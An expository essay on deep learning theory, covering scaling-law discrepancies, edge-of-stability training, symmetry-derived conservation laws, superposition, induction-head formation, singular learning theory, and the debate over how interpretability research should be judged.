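Doubling the number of weights multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or 0.95. With the published $N_c$ of $8.8 \times 10^{13}$, going from 750 million to 1.5 billion weights lowers the loss from 2.43 to 2.30, so the typical probability of the right token rises from 8.8% to 10%. Halving the loss would take about 13 doublings, or roughly 9,000 times as many weights.

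The formulas look like laws partly because they can leave out so many details. For example, a network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The constants are less interesting. Kaplan and colleagues say that $N_c$ has no fundamental meaning, because it depends on how they split text into tokens.

The laws also have limits, some of which Kaplan and colleagues pointed out. Networks with fewer than two layers did not fit the trend. The loss must eventually flatten out above zero, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A model with eight times as many weights needs about five times as much data, or it starts to overfit. With little data, a larger model can do worse. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) illustrates this with curve fitting. As adjustable numbers are added to the curve, the error on new data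 falls, rises to a peak when there are as many adjustable numbers as data points, and then falls again. The paper describes scaling laws as regularities of an idealised limit, whose assumptions fail when data or compute is scarce.

### Why the 2020 and 2022 fits disagreed

A company that wants the lowest possible loss from a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that the best number of weights grows as $C^{0.73}$, where $C$ is the amount of compute. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put the exponent at about 0.50. With 100 times as much compute, a company following the 2020 result would train a model 29 times as large on 3.5 times as much data, while one following the 2022 result would use ten times as much of each. Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla on this basis, and it outperformed larger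 models that had used a similar amount of compute.

To find out where the difference came from, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, imitated the 2020 set-up and then changed one thing at a time. They used more than 900 training runs and two collections of web text:

| Set-up | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
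|---|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 study | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Also reduce the learning rate over each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, without that reduction | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The last layer of a language model calculates a score for every possible token. Leaving this layer out of the count understated the compute by about 10% for the larger models but by about 90% for the smallest. The 2020 study gave every model the same long warm-up, a period at the start of training when the learning rate (the step size $\eta$) gradually rises, so the small models needed extra text to get through it. It also used such large batches of text for each step that small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues found that the way the learning rate falls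 later in training made little difference, although Hoffmann's team had blamed it.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace much of the gap to the 2020 study's parameter count, which left out the embedding weights. These weights are a large share of a small model. When Pearce and Song simulated the 2022 study using the 2020 study's counting method and small scale, they got exponents close to the 2020 ones.

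The wrong formula fitted the data very well, which should worry anyone looking for laws. In Porian's imitation of the 2020 set-up, the power law explained at least 99.8% of the variation in the best model size, as good a fit as after all the corrections. The error appears when someone extrapolates. Before Kaplan and colleagues adjusted their result for batch size, their exponent was 0.88. Extended to the compute that trained Chinchilla, that formula gives a best size of nearly 4 trillion weights, more than 50 times as many as Chinchilla has.

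A power law can therefore describe a training recipe accurately and still fail when someone improves the recipe. In Woodward's terms, the 2020 exponent was not very invariant. The 2022 exponent has been more invariant, since Porian and colleagues recovered it with different software and data.

Nobody has a good explanation of the exponents in scaling laws. Theorists have tried to derive them from the number of dimensions in which the data vary, from superposition, and from power laws in the tasks themselves. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can yet predict the exponents across realistic settings, and they may depend on the architecture and optimiser as well as the data.

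*thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic online response to their paper, explains why a successful prediction would matter even though the exact number is not especially important. The number depends on the data, the architecture and the training method all at once, so a theory that got it right would probably have the right concepts. A successful prediction might also help settle whether the smooth fall in loss is the sum of many small jumps, each occurring when the model suddenly learns one particular thing.

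### Training at the edge of stability

Scaling laws compare models after training. Another candidate for a law describes the weights while they are still changing.

When the loss is quadratic, gradient descent reduces it only if the step size is below 2 divided by the curvature. For a given step size, the same condition sets a limit on the curvature. With one weight $w$ and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature, each step multiplies the weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$. This brings the weight closer to the minimum at zero only if

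$$\lambda < \frac{2}{\eta}.$$

If $\eta$ is 0.1, the limit on curvature is 20. With a curvature of 25, each step multiplies the weight by −1.5, so a weight of 1 becomes −1.5, then 2.25, and keeps growing in magnitude.

A real network has many weights, and its loss curves more in some directions than in others. Researchers call the greatest curvature the sharpness. If the loss were exactly quadratic, training would diverge once the sharpness exceeded $2/\eta$, so we might expect successful training to stay well below that value.

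In 2021, Cohen and colleagues trained networks of three architectures on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, using all the photographs to calculate each step. Simon and colleagues describe how the sharpness rose to $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and then hovered at or just above that level. Changing the learning rate changed the level as the formula predicts. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

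Training does not diverge there because the loss is not exactly quadratic. A toy example with two weights, $x$ and $y$, shows how this can work. Let the loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}yx^2$, so that the curvature in the $x$ direction is $y$. The gradient with respect to $y$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$, so each step lowers $y$ by $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta x^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. When $y$ is above $2/\eta$, $x$ oscillates more and more widely. But with $\eta = 0.1$, a swing of size 1 lowers the curvature by 0.05, and a swing of size 10 lowers it by 5, so the growing oscillation soon brings the curvature back below the limit. Damian and colleagues worked out a general version of this mechanism in 2022, and later work along the same lines closely predicts the path of the weights.

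Theorists understand the plateau much better than the rise before it. They have proved that sharpness increases in some networks without a cut-off at zero, but have no quantitative explanation for realistic ones. The clean result also applies only to training that uses all the data at every step, whereas large models learn from random batches, usually with more complicated optimisers. Extending the full account to those cases is still an open problem.

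### Conservation laws that follow from symmetry

Physicists explain the conservation of energy by a symmetry, which is that the laws of motion do not change over time. Emmy Noether proved the general connection between symmetries and conserved quantities in 1918. Neural networks have symmetries too, and a similar argument applies to them.

Consider a unit with one incoming weight $a$ and one outgoing weight $b$. For an input $x$, its contribution to the output is $b\max(0, ax)$. If we double $a$ and halve $b$, the contribution stays the same. More generally, for any positive number $c$,

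$$L(ca,\, b/c) = L(a, b).$$

Since the loss doesn't change with $c$, its derivative with respect to $c$ is zero. At $c = 1$ this gives

$$a\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} - b\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = 0.$$

Now suppose the steps of gradient descent are so small that the weights change continuously. This idealisation is called gradient flow. Each weight then changes at a rate equal to minus its gradient, so

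$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(a^2 - b^2\big) = -2\Big(a\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} - b\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}\Big) = 0.$$

The difference $a^2 - b^2$ therefore keeps its starting value throughout training, whatever the data are.

We can use this to predict where training will end. Suppose the input is 1, the desired output is 2, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab - 2)^2$. If the weights start at $a = 1.75$ and $b = 0.25$, then $a^2 - b^2 = 3$. When training ends, $ab$ must be 2 and $a^2 - b^2$ must still be 3, so the weights finish at $a = 2$ and $b = 1$. If both weights start at 1, then $a^2 - b^2 = 0$ and both finish at about 1.41.

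The law is only approximate when training takes finite steps. A single step with $\eta = 0.1$ from the first starting point changes $a^2 - b^2$ from 3 to 2.93. The error per step is proportional to $\eta^2$, so smaller steps conserve the quantity better.

According to Simon and colleagues, researchers first noticed such quantities in networks without a cut-off and considered them a curiosity. Researchers have since derived others from symmetries of attention layers and the layers that rescale activations. These results are all theorems about gradient flow, so an experiment can't refute them, but it can show how far a particular training run departs from gradient flow.

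The example with two weights also shows how little such a law reveals about what a network does. The network with weights 2 and 1 and the network with two weights of 1.41 have different conserved quantities, but they give the same output for every input. The law would also hold if the network were trained on random noise.

### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues believe results like these are the beginnings of a theory called learning mechanics. In mechanics, forces move objects through space, and in training, gradients move a network's weights through the space of possible weights. In their view, the theory should start from the rules of training, make quantitative predictions and be explicit about where it stops working. Like the physics of gases, it would mostly describe averages and totals rather than individual weights.

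They offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

1. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, much as physicists can solve the hydrogen atom.
2. Networks often become simpler to describe when their width or depth approaches infinity. The ideal gas law similarly comes from a limit of infinitely many particles but describes real gases well.
3. Simple empirical laws describe some large-scale quantities, including loss and sharpness.
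4. Researchers can separate the effects of some hyperparameters (settings such as learning rate and width) from the rest of training.
5. Different systems behave alike in many respects. For example, image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

The two-weight network gives a taste of the exact solutions. Suppose training should make the product $u = ab$ equal to some strength $s$, and both weights start out small and equal. Under gradient flow,

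$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s - u).$$

$u$ barely grows at first, then rises quickly and levels off at $s$. If $u$ starts at 0.01, the network takes 0.75 units of time to get halfway to a strength of 4, but 2.3 units to get halfway to a strength of 1. In 2014, Saxe and colleagues showed that larger networks without a cut-off can learn a task as a set of such components, starting with the strongest. The exact solution doesn't cover ordinary networks, but they also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones.

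Work on infinite width has had the clearest practical result. If theorists scale a network's output by one over the square root of its width, each hidden weight hardly moves during training, and the features stay as they were at the start. If they scale it by one over the width, the weights have to move much further, and the network learns features. Greg Yang and colleagues extended this analysis to deep networks and derived µP, a rule for adjusting settings as a network gets wider. The best learning rate otherwise changes with width, but µP lets engineers find a good one on a small model and use it on a large one.

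Simon and colleagues admit that the theory behind µP doesn't fully explain why it works so well, because practical networks are much narrower than the theory assumes. They call the belief that real networks approximate infinite ones the "Discretization Hypothesis", and say it would be refuted by a general benefit of finite size that researchers could not obtain in any other way.

Their list of empirical laws includes several besides those for loss and sharpness:

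| Regularity | What researchers find | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Neural collapse | Late in training, the activations for each class cluster around an average, and the averages are equally far apart | The last hidden layer of classifiers; the theoretical explanation assumes a little weight decay |
| Neural feature ansatz | The first layer's weights line up with the directions in which the output is most sensitive to the input | Often accurate but inexact; similar patterns appear in deeper layers |
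| Linear scaling rule | Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size, with half as many steps, leaves the path of the weights nearly unchanged | Ordinary gradient descent on random batches; other optimisers seem to need a square-root rule |

The company Imbue, where Jamie Simon works, compares scaling laws and the edge of stability to the gas laws in its summary of the paper by Simon and colleagues. The comparison seems fair, since chemists used the gas laws for a long time before anyone derived them from the motion of molecules. But science has also produced regularities that no one has explained, such as Bode's formula for the planets, so a good empirical fit justifies looking for a theory but isn't evidence that one exists.

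### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They expect to need all three, with interpretability connecting the other two.

They call interpretability "largely a qualitative science", but they do not mean this as an insult. They suggest trying to write down a formula that tells dogs from cats using the brightness of each pixel. People invented deep learning because nobody could write such a formula, so it is unsurprising that the parts of a network that recognise dogs have no compact formula either. Conversely, they expect learning mechanics to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself.

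The judgement is right about most research on language models, where a typical result is a diagram of features with labels chosen by people. It is less accurate for small networks trained on mathematical tasks. Nanda and colleagues wrote down a formula for their network's scores and measured how much of the variation in those scores it explained. McCracken and colleagues predicted that the number of frequencies would grow with the logarithm of the modulus. These tasks already had a mathematical description, which supports the point about dogs and cats. The obstacle seems to be the subject matter, so more rigorous methods might not remove it.

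The two fields could still help each other. Interpretability researchers usually assume that features are directions, that a circuit occupies a limited part of the network, and that only a few features matter for any one input. Simon and colleagues think theorists could work out when these assumptions hold. In return, interpretability researchers give theorists things to explain, such as induction heads and the circles in networks that do modular addition. But how to define a feature formally is still an open problem in learning mechanics.

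### What the aggregate laws miss

Simon and colleagues warn that most large-scale measurements follow no simple law, or appear to follow none until someone finds the right quantity to compare them with. Researchers can measure almost anything about a network, so some of the patterns they find will be accidents, and people write about the regularities that worked out. The episode with the 2020 scaling law shows that a close fit is not a sufficient safeguard.

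Laws about averages also reveal little about what a network represents. Loss depends on the representations, but very different ones can give the same loss. A study by He and colleagues found that language models with nearly identical accuracy used different numbers of attention heads for the same job, a difference that a scaling law would not have predicted.

An average can also hide rare behaviour. If a model does something strange on one token in 100,000, and its loss on that token is higher by 10, its average loss rises by only 0.0001. Doubling a model from 750 million to 1.5 billion weights changes the loss by about 0.13, which is more than a thousand times as much. Average loss is therefore almost no help in predicting whether a model will behave badly in unusual circumstances.

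Some aggregate laws, including neural collapse and the neural feature ansatz, do concern representations. But neural collapse produces the same arrangement whether the classes are breeds of dog or types of cloud, and it doesn't explain how the network recognises any of them. The ansatz comes closer to explaining this because it connects the weights to what the network responds to. To use it, though, we first have to measure how the trained network's output varies with its input.

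### Sceptics and replies

Many AI researchers gave up on theory about ten years ago. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* traces this loss of optimism, with some admitted exaggeration, to a 2016 paper by Zhang and colleagues. They showed that ordinary networks can perfectly learn randomly assigned picture labels, which contain nothing that could help with new pictures. When the labels are real, the same kind of network does well on new pictures. So a theory that considers only the network and the training method can't explain why the network generalises.

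One objection of this kind is that decades of effort have produced no theory. Simon and colleagues answer that large networks are recent, that researchers can now test ideas by experiment very quickly, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. Another objection is that solvable networks are far too primitive to explain a language model, and they answer that theories of small pieces of the process are already useful. Other critics say that the field needs a theory of data instead, and Simon and colleagues reply that it needs both. That is sensible, but they concede a lot by saying it, because there is no satisfactory theory of data either.

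They also consider the objection that AI systems will understand themselves before people do. They think experts will probably remain involved during any transition, and that people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can follow themselves.

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, agree that practice has far outpaced theory, and they also look to physics for a remedy. Among other things, they value physicists' habit of working in tractable limits and stating where each result is valid.

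Other responses since April have been more critical. *Quick Paper Review*, posted online within days, calls the paper closer to a manifesto than a neutral assessment. Its main complaint is that the theory has mostly explained things people already knew, with µP as the one notable exception. The reviewer argues that even that rule can be derived from a simple toy model or found by trial and error. The reviewer also objects to the scope of the title, arguing that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithm a particular network has learned, so even a complete success would fall short of a scientific theory of deep learning.

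Three days later the same reviewer partly took this back in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. After reading further, the reviewer concluded that the research behind µP belonged to a tradition that had built up results over years and made falsifiable predictions, which experiments then confirmed, rather than being one person's lucky stroke. But the reviewer still considered a theory that explains why networks generalise, why some architectures work and which features a network learns "far from established".

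The retraction answers the charge that theorists can't predict anything, but not the objection about scope. Simon and colleagues would probably accept most of that objection, because they never claim that learning mechanics will describe everything. The remaining disagreement is mainly about how much of deep learning an account must cover to count as a theory of it.

One reader of *Quick Paper Review* suggested a useful comparison between the properties of networks and those of materials. Gas laws are general because almost any substance behaves like a gas under the right conditions, whatever its molecules are like. The strength of a piece of metal, however, can depend on the flaws in that particular sample. Loss is like the pressure of a gas, at least over a wide range of designs. Circuits may have some properties of each kind. In Trott's experiment, the heads that attend to the preceding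 token appeared at nearly the same time in models of different sizes, but their positions varied.

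## Whether laws can explain why particular mechanisms form

A scaling law for loss holds regardless of which features a network contains. A law about mechanisms would have to refer to features or circuits and support predictions about them in networks nobody has examined. Researchers have come closest to such a law with superposition, where a network stores more features than it has neurons, and with the formation of induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated sequence.

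### When a network stores an extra feature

To find out when superposition happens, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a very small network in which they chose the features themselves. It receives a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, one for each feature, squeezes them into a shorter list $h$ of $m$ numbers, and tries to recover the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \max(0,\; W^{\mathsf T} h + b).$$

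Each column of $W$ is the direction that stands for one feature. A feature is absent (zero) with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Training reduces the squared error, weighted by the importance $I_i$ of each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

Importance stands for how much a feature helps with the task. For example, a floppy-ear detector is very useful to a network that classifies dog breeds.

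Elhage and colleagues gave the network five features of different importance and only two dimensions to store them in. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

None of this happens without the cut-off at zero. In a network that lacks it, the loss behaves roughly like

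$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_i\cdot W_j)^2.$$

Storing a feature reduces the sum on the left, but any overlap between directions increases the sum on the right, which measures interference. Storing more features than there are dimensions never gives a net benefit in such a network. The cut-off changes this by setting negative interference to zero.

We can see the effect with two features, "car" and "dog", and one dimension. The network can store only the car, with weights (1, 0), or both in opposite directions, with weights (1, −1). In the second arrangement the stored number is the strength of the car minus the strength of the dog:

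| Car | Dog | Stored number | Recovered car | Recovered dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Recovery is perfect unless a car and a dog appear together. Let each be present with probability $p = 1 - S$, and let the car have importance 1 and the dog importance $I$. To keep the sums short, set $b$ to zero when the network stores both, and let it guess the dog's average strength when it stores only the car. The average losses are then

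$$L_{\text{both}} = \frac{(1+I)\,p^2}{6}, \qquad L_{\text{car only}} = I\Big(\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}\Big).$$

If the car and the dog are equally important and each is present 10% of the time, storing both gives a loss of 0.003, against 0.031 for storing only the car. If each is present 90% of the time, storing both gives 0.27 and storing only the car gives 0.098, so the network does better to drop the dog. The two options give equal losses when each is present with probability $p = 4/7$, or about 57%. If the dog is only a tenth as important as the car, the losses are equal at 16%.

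At the crossing point, the lowest possible loss barely changes, but the best weight for the dog jumps from −1 to 0. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, the physicists' term for events such as freezing. They compared the losses of the possible arrangements mathematically, then trained ten networks at each combination of sparsity and importance. The trained networks showed a similar sudden switch.

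This is a quantitative statement about features, and it supports counterfactuals. If cars and dogs became common enough in the data, the network would stop storing both. Applying the result to a real network is much harder, because nobody has a list of its features, let alone their frequencies and importance. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would carry over. They also suspected that some of the geometry, such as the pentagons, was peculiar to the toy network. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) simplifies the problem by making all features equally important. It then distinguishes networks that store no more features than they have dimensions, networks that store more but still sacrifice some, and networks that store them all.

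Defining a feature is also a long-standing difficulty. Elhage and colleagues used a working definition of a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to representing. This assumes that large networks dedicate neurons to the same properties, which is a kind of universality, so the definition can't be used to argue for universality.

### From overlapping directions to a law about loss

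In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used nearly the same toy network to explain why loss falls as models get wider. If a network stores only the most common features, without overlap, its loss comes from the features it drops. How loss falls with width then depends on how quickly feature frequencies fall from the most common to the rarest.

If the network instead stores almost everything, its loss comes mainly from interference. When many directions are packed into $m$ dimensions as evenly as possible, the average squared overlap between two of them is about $1/m$. Since the loss is a squared error,

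$$L \propto \frac{1}{m},$$

and doubling the width halves the loss. The frequencies hardly matter, unless they fall very steeply, in which case the loss falls faster still.

Liu and colleagues switched the toy network between these two regimes without changing the data. Strong weight decay made the network drop features, while reversed weight decay, which pushed each direction towards a length of 1, made it store nearly all of them. The loss followed the matching formula in each case. This is good evidence that superposition causes the $1/m$ scaling in the toy network.

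They then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the last layer, which scores the possible next tokens. The squared overlaps fell roughly as $1/m$. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as $1/m^{0.91 \pm 0.04}$. The exponent is close to the predicted 1, although the gap is more than twice the uncertainty. They inferred an exponent of 0.88 from the published Chinchilla results.

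The match is encouraging, but other explanations could produce a similar exponent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that these measurements concern the last layer and do not identify what makes the whole network's loss fall. It suggests changing a model's width or the frequency of its features and checking whether interference predicts the change in loss. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that intermediate layers must also add errors, and that they don't know why language models have such strong superposition.

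Even if the explanation is right, a researcher couldn't use the law to find out what a given neuron responds to. The law is so general because it doesn't depend on which features the network stores.

### How an induction head works

With induction heads, the thing to be explained is one particular circuit. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads in different layers work together. Take the text "The cat sat. The cat", and ignore the full stop. The earlier head copies information about each token into the token after it:

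| Position | Token | Added by the earlier head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | nothing |
| 2 | cat | preceded by "The" |
| 3 | sat | preceded by "cat" |
| 4 | The | preceded by "sat" |
| 5 | cat | preceded by "The" |

At position 5, the model has to predict the next token. The later head, the induction head proper, looks for a position marked as preceded by "cat". It finds position 3 and makes the token there, "sat", more likely. The induction head needs the labels from the earlier head, so ordinary single-layer models don't form this circuit.

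The rule works for any pair of tokens. Olsson and colleagues tested heads on repeated random sequences to check that they follow the rule and that the model isn't just recalling common phrases. They suspected that in large models the same heads also match similar tokens, such as a word and its translation, but could not prove that the heads work this way in general.

### An abrupt change early in training

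Language models usually predict later tokens in a passage better than earlier ones, because they have more context. Olsson and colleagues measured this ability, which they call in-context learning, as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, and tracked it through training in dozens of models. Models with more than one layer acquired most of the ability within a narrow window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a small bump.

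Olsson and colleagues tested whether induction heads cause learning from context by altering the architecture to make induction easier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts that one-layer models then gained an ability to learn from context that they otherwise never develop, and that the transition came earlier in deeper models. This is better evidence of causation than the coincidence in timing. For large models, though, Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlational evidence that induction heads are responsible for most learning from context, and in 2025 Yin and Steinhardt attributed learning from a few worked examples to a different set of heads.

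Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied why induction heads appear so suddenly. They trained models on artificial data and held chosen groups of activations fixed throughout training to see which parts of the circuit could still develop. They identified three smaller circuits whose interaction produces the sudden change. This explains the origin of a mechanism by describing other mechanisms, and it isn't yet a law.

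### Predicting when the heads will form

The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is not a constant of nature. In other models, researchers have seen induction heads form after as few as 64 million tokens. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the timing depends on the batch size $B$ (the number of passages in each training step) and the context size $C$ (the number of tokens in each passage). The number of steps before the heads begin to form is about

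$$U = \frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the passage length reduces the number of steps to about 1,800, but each step now covers twice as much text, so the model trains on 60 million tokens before the heads appear.

Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion weights, made no significant difference. Across all settings, the predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. Part of that agreement is automatic, because both numbers are a count of steps multiplied by the same $B$ and $C$. The formula is still useful because anyone can apply it before training begins.

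Aoyama and colleagues also varied the data. They measured how often a token recurs in a passage (frequency) and how often it is followed by the same token as before (reliability). Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9. They did not form with a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, although the text contained just as many repeated pairs. That makes sense, because copying the token that followed last time is a poor strategy if it is wrong nine times out of ten.

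The formula for timing was fitted to experiments, like the scaling laws for loss, and doesn't explain why its exponents are 0.37 and 0.62. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, tried to derive the formation of the heads from the rules of training. Their simplified two-layer transformer receives $N$ item-label pairs and must then give the label of one of the items. If each item is a list of $D$ numbers, the network has $28D^2$ weights, or 280,000 when $D$ is 100.

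They proved that under certain conditions, just 19 numbers describe all those weights throughout training, however large $D$ is. The proof uses a symmetry of the data: the items are random, with no preferred direction, so rotating all of them leaves the data statistically the same. The average gradient must therefore also stay the same under the rotation, so weights that start at zero can only ever form a few simple patterns.

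In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers grew large, and they correspond to the three steps of an induction head:

- attending from each label to the item before it;
- attending from the final item to the label that has been matched with that item;
- giving that label as the answer.

When Muşat and colleagues allowed only these three numbers to change, training went much the same way, and slightly faster.

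They then worked out that the steps develop in reverse order. Before the attention layers have learned anything, they return an average of everything in the context. The correct label is a small part of that average, so the network gains a little by learning to output it. Once it does, training pushes the later attention layer to find the right label, and after that it strongly pushes the earlier layer to match labels with items. The output step develops in a time proportional to $N$. The whole circuit takes a time proportional to $N^2$, so it takes about four times as long to form when there are twice as many pairs.

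Aoyama and colleagues found that longer contexts make induction heads form in fewer training steps, whereas Muşat and colleagues proved that longer contexts delay them. Both results can be right about the networks they describe. A longer context contains more text per step and more repetitions, which both help induction heads form, but it also makes the right token harder to find. Muşat and colleagues assumed that every step uses the whole range of possible data and that every context contains exactly one useful match, so in their network a longer context only makes the match harder to find. A general statement such as "longer contexts delay induction heads" would therefore be false, and a law that covered both cases would need to include all three effects.

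### Training as a series of transitions

Researchers were fortunate with induction heads because they already knew what to look for. In developmental interpretability, researchers look for such transitions in training without assuming beforehand which mechanism will form. They use Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that relates what a model learns to the shape of its loss around a solution.

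Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, which describes the weight settings near a trained solution whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ gets smaller, the volume of these settings shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon^{\lambda}$. If there is one weight, $w$, and the loss is $w^2$, the settings lie between $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Making $\epsilon$ 100 times smaller makes that range 10 times narrower, so $\lambda = 1/2$. Adding a second weight that has no effect on the loss leaves $\lambda$ at 1/2, but if the loss also includes the second weight's square, $\lambda$ rises to 1. A low $\lambda$ therefore means that many weights can move without changing what the network does.

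The theory also gives a reason to expect abrupt changes. After $n$ examples, it favours solutions with a low value of

$$nL + \lambda \ln n,$$

where $L$ is the average loss. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.5 and a $\lambda$ of 10, and a more complex one has a loss of 0.4 and a $\lambda$ of 40. The simple solution scores better up to about 2,300 examples, and then the complex one takes over. As with the car and the dog, a gradual change in conditions leads to a sudden change in the best arrangement.

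This formula comes from Bayesian statistics, which considers all possible settings of the weights together, whereas gradient descent follows a single path. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether real training goes through such transitions. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) cites two 2025 studies, by Hoogland et al. and Wang et al., which found that $\lambda$ marks stages of learning in small transformers.

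Researchers can measure $\lambda$ automatically for every component at every saved stage of training, whereas they have to work out circuits by hand, usually for one task at a time. But a change in $\lambda$ shows at best where and when to look for the circuit, not which computation has changed.

### Four assumptions that a theory would have to derive

The theories of superposition and induction heads take for granted some of the four working assumptions that Simon and colleagues would like learning mechanics to derive or correct:

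| Assumption | Meaning | Status in these theories |
|---|---|---|
| Linear representation | Features are directions | Built into the toy network, which multiplies the features by fixed weights |
| Locality | A feature or circuit occupies a limited part of the network | Partly tested: three of Muşat's 19 numbers matter, but that network has only two heads |
| Sparsity | Each feature or circuit matters for only a few inputs | Built into the toy network's data |
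| Composition | Complex computations consist of simpler ones | Derived in one case, where two attention layers learn to work together |

Linear representation is probably the assumption researchers rely on most. Elhage and colleagues argue that because most of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums, a neuron can detect a feature in one step if the feature is a direction, while other formats generally take more layers to decode. This is a sensible explanation of why directions would be common, but it doesn't show that networks use nothing else.

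Networks also use formats other than single directions. The network that adds modulo 113 places each number on several circles, each of which takes two directions. The cosine alone can't distinguish 50 from 63, because they are mirror images on every circle, so a number corresponds to a position defined by both directions together. In 2024, Engels and colleagues found that some language models also arrange the days of the week in a circle.

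Letting a feature consist of several directions could save the assumption in some cases, but not all. In 2024, Csordás and colleagues found small networks that record a token's position in a sequence by the size of their activations, using the same directions for every position.

A theory could be most useful where the assumption fails. Someone who already knew that the symmetries of addition can force a model to arrange numbers in a closed loop would look for a circle instead of searching for 113 separate directions.

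### What a theory of origins can explain

Simon and colleagues hope that a theory of training will do for interpretability what the theory of evolution did for biology. They echo Naomi Saphra, who made the comparison in 2022, and the biologists' saying that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution.

The comparison is good in one respect, because some facts about an organism are hard to understand until we know its history. Similarly, the adding network has a sixth frequency that it hardly uses, which may just be left over from training.

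Theorists of neural networks have an advantage over Darwin because they know the exact rule that changes the weights and can record every step. That is why Muşat and colleagues could prove the order in which the parts of a circuit develop, which biologists can rarely do for an organ.

But evolution didn't make anatomy unnecessary. William Harvey showed in 1628 that the heart pumps blood around the body, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory. Natural selection explains why animals have hearts, but biologists had to look inside a frog to learn how many chambers its heart has, because nobody could deduce the number from natural selection alone.

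Research on induction heads has followed the same order. Researchers first described the circuit in small models, and others later asked when it forms. Aoyama and colleagues needed that description to recognise the heads they were timing, as did Muşat and colleagues to see that their three numbers made up an induction head. The theory from Muşat and colleagues explains why a network trained on that task develops the circuit, but researchers still have to examine a particular language model to find out which of its heads do the copying and what else those heads do.

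## Whether usefulness or true understanding should measure success

Working out which attention heads in a language model copy text, and what else those heads do, can take months, so researchers need a way to decide whether the result was worth the effort. An engineer would judge an interpretability tool successful if it solved a problem better than simpler tools do, even if nobody could fully explain why it worked. A scientist would ask whether the explanation of what the heads do is true, and would test it with predictions that could fail.

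Research can meet one of these standards without meeting the other. Someone could explain a circuit correctly and have no use for the explanation, or catch a model lying by using a direction in its activations that nobody understands. In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI published essays that favored different standards.

### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping to turn any pattern of activations into a list of readable features. It judged its autoencoders by how accurately they could reconstruct the activations from a few features at a time. The team now thinks this was a mistake. Its autoencoders improved on that measure, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for the features to be useful.

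The team had other reasons to doubt that complete reverse engineering was feasible. Features may be spread over several layers. Recent models also write out long chains of reasoning and use software tools, so a single pass through the network is only a small part of what they do. And when researchers disable one component, others often compensate ("self-repair"), which makes the disabled component look less important than it was. The team calls complete reverse engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't claim that it is impossible or that everyone should stop trying.

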